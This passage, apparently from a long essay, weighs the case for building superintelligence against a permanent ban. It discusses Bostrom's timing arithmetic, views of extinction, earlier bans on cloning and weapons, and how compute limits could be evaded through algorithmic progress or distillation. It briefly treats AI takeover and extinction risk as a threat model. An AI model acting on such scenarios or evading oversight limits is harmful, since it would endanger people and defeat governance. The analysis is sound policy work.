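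Coexistence is therefore more defensible than Torres thinks, especially with enhanced humans, but less secure than its supporters tend to assume. Those supporters would need a reason to expect the rulers' goodwill to last as long as the rulers do. A person who objects only to extinction might accept that risk if it were small enough. Someone who objects to living by another's permission doesn't need the last step of Torres's argument, because Kulveit and colleagues have described how people could come to live that way without anybody dying.

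## What would be lost if superintelligence were never built

If people never built a superintelligence, they would not need its permission to live, but they would lose whatever a good one could have done for them. On some views, that is nearly everything worth having in the future. On the same views, even a very long delay would lose little by comparison, so waiting a thousand years for superintelligence is very different from refusing it for ever.

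### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the fact that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. He estimates how many people it could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With very advanced technology, each star could power computers that perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10<sup>17</sup>:

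10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

The supercluster could therefore hold 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at once. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay in settling it would mean 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer a second. Bostrom also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a simulation would be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

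Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster would last for one billion, arriving ten million years late would waste 1% of that time, and one extra percentage point in the chance of arriving at all would make up for it. He therefore writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a 1,000-year ban on superintelligence would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

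A permanent ban would waste the whole billion years. Carl Sagan once estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity stayed on Earth at a constant population for another ten million years. That is about 4,000 times as many as have lived so far, but almost nothing next to 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an effective altruist reference work, notes that people often use Bostrom's title to mean this cost of never expanding, although strictly it means the cost of expanding late.

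Humans might settle the stars without superintelligence, though the argument assumes that nobody would. If human engineers took a million years to work out how to do it, they would use up only 0.1% of the time available. They would therefore do nearly as well as fast machines, for the same reason that delay would lose little, provided they survived that long. They might never create the simulated people, who make up nearly all of the 10<sup>38</sup>, but many opponents of superintelligence would welcome that.

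### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Existential risk covers extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a misguided world government that stopped technological progress. By 2013 he had made "permanent stagnation" a separate category, for futures in which humanity survives but never comes close to the control over nature that physics allows. A world of healthy, free and contented people who had decided against building superintelligence could fall into this category.

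It makes sense to define existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship or an irreversible collapse into subsistence farming would also ruin humanity's prospects. But the word "potential" can cover very different losses. If a girl with a gift for the violin becomes a happy carpenter, some of her potential goes unused, but nobody calls that a catastrophe, as everybody would if she died at six. Whether an empty supercluster is more like the first case or the second depends on whether it matters that the people who could have lived there never will. Calling a permanent ban on superintelligence an existential catastrophe assumes that it does matter.

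Most people who campaign about existential risk do not want a permanent ban. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger responding to Bostrom's worry that humanity might become too cautious and never build AGI. Bensinger said that anyone who thought such campaigners wanted that outcome hadn't been paying attention. He agreed that too much caution was a real risk, but thought it far smaller than the risk of too little.

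### Three views of extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether the state itself would be bad.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, nothing bad would have happened. Torres accepts a qualified version of this view. On further-loss views, the absence of people would be bad in itself. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", and Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying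 and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no people, because people suffer so much or do so much damage to nature. Almost all reject killing anyone to bring this about.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave humanity alive, so someone can think extinction would be a terrible loss without thinking the same of a ban:

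| View | What a permanent ban would lose |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Whatever actual people would miss, such as cures |
| Further loss, because more happy lives are better | Almost everything |
| Further loss, because people could become posthuman | Much of that future, if it depends on superintelligence |
| Further loss, because humanity has work to finish, such as a complete science | Whatever people could not finish by themselves |
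| Further loss, because morality, art and friendship would disappear | Very little, since these would continue |
| Pro-extinctionism | Nothing, and it might prevent a vast amount of suffering |

Only the second row makes full use of Bostrom's numbers. It expresses the total view, on which one future is better than another if it contains more total well-being. One argument for this view is that a couple would have a strong reason not to conceive a child they knew would live in constant agony, so it seems odd that the prospect of a joyful life should give them no reason to conceive one.

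But a couple who stop at two children haven't wronged the third. Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. He called this the repugnant conclusion. A defender could say that even a one-in-a-million chance that the total view is right should be enough, because 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century is so many. By that reasoning, we would always have to follow whichever moral theory gave the largest number, which seems a good reason to reject it.

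### Jonas and Scheffler on a human future

Hans Jonas and Samuel Scheffler both thought that humanity should continue, but neither thought that there should be as many people as possible. Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, and that morality would disappear with them. He concluded that nobody may act in a way that is, as Torres quotes him, "destructive of the future possibility of such life". Ten billion people on one planet would satisfy this duty as well as 10<sup>38</sup> would. Jonas also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, however great the possible benefit.

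Scheffler, an American philosopher, asked readers of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but the world would end thirty days after they died. He expected many of them to lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. In a later book, which Torres quotes, Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and family celebrations would all end with the human race.

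Scheffler's account is closer to how most people care about the future than the reply a follower of Bostrom might make, that if another century of singing is good, another galaxy of it would be better. People who want their family to continue don't usually want as many descendants as possible, and someone can love jazz without wanting it on every planet.

Wanting humanity to last is a weaker reason never to build superintelligence than it first appears. Without superintelligence, humanity would still face engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and in about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot to live on. If a superintelligence would protect people from such dangers, anyone who wants humanity to last has a reason to build one.

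*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of building AGI against the danger of waiting. Roughly, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than all other existential dangers add in that year. Ord's estimates put those other dangers at about 0.07% a year. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble with a few per cent risk from AI could be rational. Jonas would have refused the gamble, but refusing it for ever would also put humanity's existence at risk, because the other dangers would accumulate.

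### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Someone who gives no weight to unborn people still has to consider the eight billion people now alive, all of whom will die if nothing changes. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because advanced technology might arrive in time to save them from old age.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in detail. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. Their remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.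 If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the superintelligence would give people only 20 more years each, the limit would be 33%.

The choice isn't only between now and never, because safety research could lower the risk while people waited. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

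(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the present yearly death rate, which he sets at 1 in 40, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. The model gives these waiting times:

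| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

In the model, the best choice when research is slow is to launch at once, even if the chance that everyone dies is 50%, because waiting would achieve so little.

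Bostrom then adds that people would wait longer if they care less about distant years, or if each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. They would usually launch sooner if life would also be better after the launch. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully. He observes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as hardening into a "permaban". He says that none of this supports a particular policy by itself.

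### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to existential risk, left future generations out of his model. Bostrom says openly that he is setting them aside, but Häggström suspects that this lets him publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

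The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good would accept a risk of up to 50%, or up to 9% if they thought it only 10% better. Kass doubts that a much longer life would be better at all, so he would accept no risk.

Readers on the forum LessWrong made similar points when discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world they can understand. Another said that death may not be the worst outcome, because a few powerful people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in inescapable servitude.

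Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend concern for existing people's welfare as the whole of ethics, only as one part worth examining separately. He added that voters and governments care much more about current citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but most politicians would still be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive would be happy until they died.

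Another reader imagined a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. For the average person, the odds are the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everybody would find this monstrous, yet it is in one way better than risking everyone's death, since it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that 97% was only the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he was not calling that risk acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress.

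Häggström's most important objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but building superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, and many of them would refuse. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A dying woman who wanted superintelligence could also complain that nobody had asked her before banning it. Still, most people think it is worse to kill someone who never agreed to the risk than to fail to save someone, so the builders need consent more than the people who would stop them.

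### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A simpler calculation needs no assumption about how long people would live. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of them, so that delaying it by a year costs 60 million lives:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

The delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

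Whether a year of research could save more lives than the delay would lose depends partly on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. A year's work would then have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk. A delay of more than about 14 years could not save lives overall, because more people would die during it than would be saved by removing the whole risk. If the risk were 50%, the limit would be about 68 years. Counting lives alone, a permanent ban makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and that research would never change this.

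Bostrom's timing model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that rate gives an average of 40 more years of life. The real figure is 0.7%, since most people alive are still far from old age, so his model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the real figure in his formula means people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, or perhaps 8% allowing for aging, rather than 19%. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would roughly double, from 9 years to nearly 20.

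The break-even figure of 0.7 points gives no weight to future generations. Counting extinction as twice as bad as the deaths alone would halve the figure, and Bostrom's arithmetic from 2003 would shrink it to a ten-millionth of a point. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes an argument like the latter, in which the harm that delay does to living people is negligible compared with the danger to humanity's future. Without that weight on the future, 60 million deaths a year are far from negligible. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) mentions another difference between ordinary deaths and extinction. People who care about more than themselves can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't help if the children die too.

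The figure also gives every death equal weight, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill every child. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, people lose much less by dying once they have lived about 70 years, which would justify waiting considerably longer. He rejects this view, partly because more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would have given up at most a month of their last year for excellent health.

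A delay might also do harm by pushing development towards less careful companies or countries, in which case waiting a year might even raise the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the danger of such rule would be lower than it is now.

### Medicine without superintelligence

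The most favourable assumption for the builders is that superintelligence would save everyone who now dies. Slow clinical trials are a weaker objection to this than they seem, because even if trials took ten years, launching superintelligence a year later would still delay the cures by a year. Whether people could get the cures without superintelligence matters more.

Many deaths could be prevented without new science. Nearly five million children under five die every year, mostly of things that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Narrow AI has also produced discoveries. DeepMind's AlphaFold does little except predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But most people die of diseases of old age, and no narrow system has yet come close to stopping ageing.

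Bostrom accepts that medical progress would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during the wait than now die in ten years. A reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper covers this possibility only in a few side calculations and includes no estimate of how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the wait, and said that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up its development.

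If narrower AI could eventually end death from disease and ageing, even a permanent ban on superintelligence would lead to only a limited number of extra deaths. Suppose that scientists using tools of the kind Aguirre proposes would need 20 years longer than a superintelligence to do this. At 60 million deaths a year, the delay would mean 1.2 billion deaths, so the ban would save lives on balance if superintelligence carried more than about a 15% risk of killing everyone. If the scientists needed 50 years longer, the threshold would be 37%. It would return to about 97% only if they could never succeed. For people now alive, the case against a permanent ban therefore depends heavily on what human scientists could eventually do with good tools, which nobody knows.

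What would be lost also depends on what the ban covers. The October statement, at least as Mowshowitz reads it, would still allow ordinary AI, but Stop AI's ban would take away general-purpose models that medical researchers already use.

### The future opponents want

Opponents of superintelligence have written much more about what they fear than about what they want, but Aguirre's essay and the Pro-Human AI Declaration outline the future they want. AI would remain a tool, and people would go on making the decisions and doing most of the work they care about. A girl born in 2100 might live to 110 with her mind intact, thanks to drugs scientists found with AI's help. She would still die, after her parents and before her children. Her vote would help decide who governed her. If she became a mathematician, a program might check her proofs, but no machine would have finished the subject before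 she was born.

Opponents would disagree about some of this. Hawley would want people to drive the trucks. Hughes would let the girl have gene therapies that made her live much longer, while Kass would think 110 years enough. Elmore would let people decide how much more AI they wanted.

A future without superintelligence may not seem very humane to a 35-year-old woman with motor neurone disease. If only a superintelligence could find a cure in time, a ban would mean letting her die so that other people can keep a way of life they prefer. People who want to delay superintelligence until it is safe can tell her that nobody has the right to risk eight billion lives to save the sick, but people who want it never to be built would have to refuse her even after that risk had gone.

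## Whether a permanent ban could last

People who would reject superintelligence even if it were no longer dangerous need a permanent ban. A pause is easier to sustain because it has to last only until somebody meets its conditions. A small yearly risk that a ban collapses adds up, as does a small yearly risk of losing control of a superintelligence. At 1% a year, the ban has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Governments might restore the ban after a collapse, before anyone had finished building a superintelligence. Even so, an objection that only slightly weakens the case for a pause can defeat the case for a permanent ban.

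### The inevitability argument

Many people think that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually build it. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states a careful version of this view, the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Refusing to fund one line of research only delays the result, because progress elsewhere opens another route or makes the neglected one easy. If governments banned large AI models in 2027, engineers would still improve chips for weather forecasting and neuroscientists would still map brains. By 2150, such advances might let a few students build AI systems that the largest companies can't build today.

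The conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though other research continued. A successful ban would have that result, so someone who cites the conjecture against a ban is assuming that the ban will fail. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. For decades Japan has had the plutonium and the engineers to make nuclear weapons, and it hasn't made any. But only one government had to hold back in that case. If a few students could build a superintelligence, every such group in the world would have to hold back.

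Rivalry between states makes the argument stronger. A government might prefer a world without superintelligence and still fear being the only one without it. For now, fear of misalignment weakens the temptation to cheat, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence would risk its own destruction. If researchers solved alignment, that restraint would disappear, and the first country to cheat could hope to cure its sick and dominate its rivals. A conditional pause might well end at that point, but a permanent ban would have to continue through what would probably be its hardest test.

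### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy's essay in Wired (2000) is still the best-known argument for giving up whole fields of research. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics frightened him because their products, such as an engineered germ, might copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies, while a nuclear bomb requires rare materials. He considered defensive shields but decided that they would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

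Joy acknowledged that this would be hard. Governments could keep nuclear weapons research in national laboratories, and instruments could detect a test from far away. But companies were developing the new technologies for sale, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary businesses and their computers. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

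Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared many of Joy's fears and had helped alert him to the dangers, but he thought that giving up broad fields would be "economic suicide" for any company or country. He also expected it to drive the work underground and leave it to less responsible people, such as terrorists. Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

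A ban on superintelligence is narrower than what Joy wanted, and it would not be economically ruinous if every competitor obeyed it. Terrorists would also struggle to hide a data centre with 100,000 chips. Kurzweil's stronger objection is that dangerous and useful technologies are hard to separate. The chips and methods that would produce a superintelligence also produce systems that help doctors, so a fine-grained rule needs a limit that inspectors can check.

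### What made earlier bans hold or fail

Countries have tried to ban several technologies, with mixed results:

| Ban | Main dates | Known breaches | Who might gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | European protocol 1998, UN declaration 2005 | None confirmed | Hardly anyone |
| Editing embryos that become children | European convention 1997, Chinese criminal law 2021 | Three children in China, 2018–19 | Clinics, if editing became safe |
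| Biological weapons | Treaty 1972, in force 1975 | Secret Soviet programme, which Russia admitted in 1992 | Armies, especially those without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear weapons, except for five recognised powers | Treaty 1968, in force 1970 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Any government that fears invasion |

The UN declaration on cloning isn't binding, and some countries have no law against cloning people. In 2002 a company linked to a UFO religion said it had cloned a baby but never produced evidence. The bans have probably held because few people want a clone. An army that cloned its best soldier would wait eighteen years for a recruit who might not want to be a soldier. IVF already gives many infertile couples a child.

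Genome editing is more tempting. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no clear penalty. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court sent him to prison for three years, and China then strengthened the ban by making the practice a crime. The ban has not yet been tested by a safe technique that many parents would pay for, but in 2025 American start-ups began raising money to look for one.

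Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up American biological weapons. Joy explains that the decision was self-interested, since these weapons were hard to invent but easy for poorer enemies to copy. The United States also had nuclear weapons and so lost little. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

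The temptation to build nuclear weapons was stronger still. Joy recounts how work on the first bomb continued after Germany surrendered, even though the original reason for it was gone. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Only nine have it now, partly because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, and partly because the United States promised to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

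Superintelligence would tempt states more than any of these technologies, because it promises both military power and enormous profits. But building it may be easier to detect than making germs. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips, and its files may take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because controlling them afterwards would be much harder.

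He also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The last of those treaties expired in February 2026, and its inspections had stopped six years earlier. Such agreements could support a pause of some decades, but their history is less encouraging for a permanent ban. The nuclear treaty has also survived several breaches, whereas a single breach might permanently end a ban on superintelligence.

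### Why a limit on computing power weakens

Inspectors can count chips, so several proposals limit the computation used for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical limit. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is the strictest, while Aguirre would allow up to 10<sup>27</sup>.

A fixed limit weakens because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, estimates that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose that with today's methods a superintelligence would take a hundred times as much, or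 10<sup>28</sup>. The time until somebody could train one without breaking the limit is:

years = log(10<sup>28</sup> ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

With MIRI's limit, the computation needed has to fall by a factor of 10,000. At tenfold a year, that takes four years.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Limit of 10<sup>27</sup> | Limit of 10<sup>25</sup> | Limit of 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
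| 50-fold | 7 months | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1.1-fold | 24 years | 72 years | 97 years |

The figure of 10<sup>28</sup> operations is only a guess, but if the computation needed falls tenfold a year, even a figure a thousand times higher would add only three years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. After six years at that rate, the computation needed would be 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A university department could own 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Scher and colleagues calculate could perform that many operations in about a week.

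These estimates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a typical fall of about tenfold a year, but its individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. Progress might also slow under a lasting limit, because some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better methods may have made runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations only 20 times more efficient over a decade, whereas an earlier estimate for AI overall was 22,000 times. But MIRI's limit is 100 million times larger than those small runs, so it leaves plenty of room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers permanently denied more computing power might focus on improving small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

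Developers could also get round the limit without training a large model from scratch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several methods, including giving a finished model longer to think and training a small model with help from a larger one. AI systems might find further improvements themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. This would require AI to take over research tasks fast enough and to get more and more research out of each chip. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could slow progress considerably. Still, a treaty that left capable models free to do AI research could not rely on fixed hardware to stop progress.

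Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research too, like those in MIRI's treaty. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the field, so a secret project would have trouble recruiting them without anyone noticing.

Under MIRI's limit, and with the same guess of 10<sup>28</sup>, a 20-year pause would work if research controls kept the computation needed from falling by more than about 1.6-fold a year. No fixed limit would work forever unless methods stopped improving or the computation needed reached a floor. There may be a floor, but it could be low. A human brain learns for thirty years on about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American home uses in six months, although much of the brain's ability comes from evolution.

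### Surveillance and world government

Peter Thiel thinks that people who want controls like these could bring about something worse than the dangers they fear. Reason (2025) quotes lectures in which he describes the Antichrist of the 21st century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He expects this figure to take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Thiel names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", because he believes they want a world government to stop science. Fortune (2026) remarks that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. That is a good reason to be suspicious of his motives, but the argument doesn't depend on them, or on the Bible:

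1. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to bind every country for ever.
2. Only a world authority with intrusive surveillance could enforce it.
3. If that authority became tyrannical, nobody could escape it or remove it.
4. A permanent tyranny might be as bad as the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes what such surveillance could look like. Bostrom considers a future invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city. To survive it, states might need what he calls a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would scan for suspicious behaviour, and officers could send a drone to investigate. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. He mentions AI among the technologies that tempt states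 rather than individuals, and for these he thinks the reliable solution is effective global governance.

Thiel has some reason to find this alarming, but he misreads the paper. Bostrom wanted stronger policing and global governance partly so that science could safely continue. He warned that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good, and he did not say whether the benefits outweighed such dangers. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development but not science as a whole.

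The second step of the argument overstates what a pause would require. As long as a superintelligence would take a vast data centre, inspectors can watch data centres and chip factories and leave people's homes alone. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades without a world government. A coalition led by the United States and China might be enough, though Barnett accepts that in extreme cases it might have to use military force against a country that refused to comply. The argument is stronger against a permanent ban, because if improving methods kept reducing the computing power needed, inspectors would eventually have to watch laboratories, offices and perhaps bedrooms. To avoid that, opponents of superintelligence would have to stop much of computer science, which raises another form of Thiel's complaint.

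Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence would concentrate power even more. A tyrant who enforced a ban would still need officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders as the KGB unit did in 1991, while a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence would not. If the superintelligence obeyed nobody, people would have no say. So someone who opposes a ban only because it could lead to tyranny has at least as much reason to oppose superintelligence.

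Thiel could answer that several rival superintelligences would keep one another in check, whereas a ban would have a single enforcer. The rivals might do so, but ordinary people could still end up with no power over any of them. His concern about the enforcer is more serious, because whoever controlled the world's chips would be in the best position to build a superintelligence secretly. A ban would therefore be safer if rival countries inspected each other and none of them controlled the inspectorate. A ban is the better option if inspectors can enforce it at data centres, but the choice is much closer if it requires everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

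### A ban that each generation renews

A permanent ban can be revocable. People who abolished slavery meant to abolish it forever, yet legislatures could in principle bring it back, and each generation chooses not to. Countries could likewise agree to ban superintelligence for 25 years at a time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

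Regular votes on whether to renew the ban would answer part of Thiel's objection, because people could end the ban if its enforcers abused their power, provided that the enforcers couldn't rig the vote. Regular votes would also weaken the charge that a ban throws away humanity's long-run potential, because later generations could still choose to build a superintelligence, whereas they may be unable to reverse a decision to build one. But the votes wouldn't help people who died during the ban of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

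A ban that has to be renewed is less certain to last. If each generation had a 90% chance of renewing it, the ban would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. The odds could improve if people grew attached to a world without superintelligence, as they did to a world without slavery. They could also get worse, because a generation that had never seen the danger might not understand why earlier ones feared it. Someone who believes that building a superintelligence would always be wrong can still argue for renewal every time, but would have to rely on later generations to keep making the argument.
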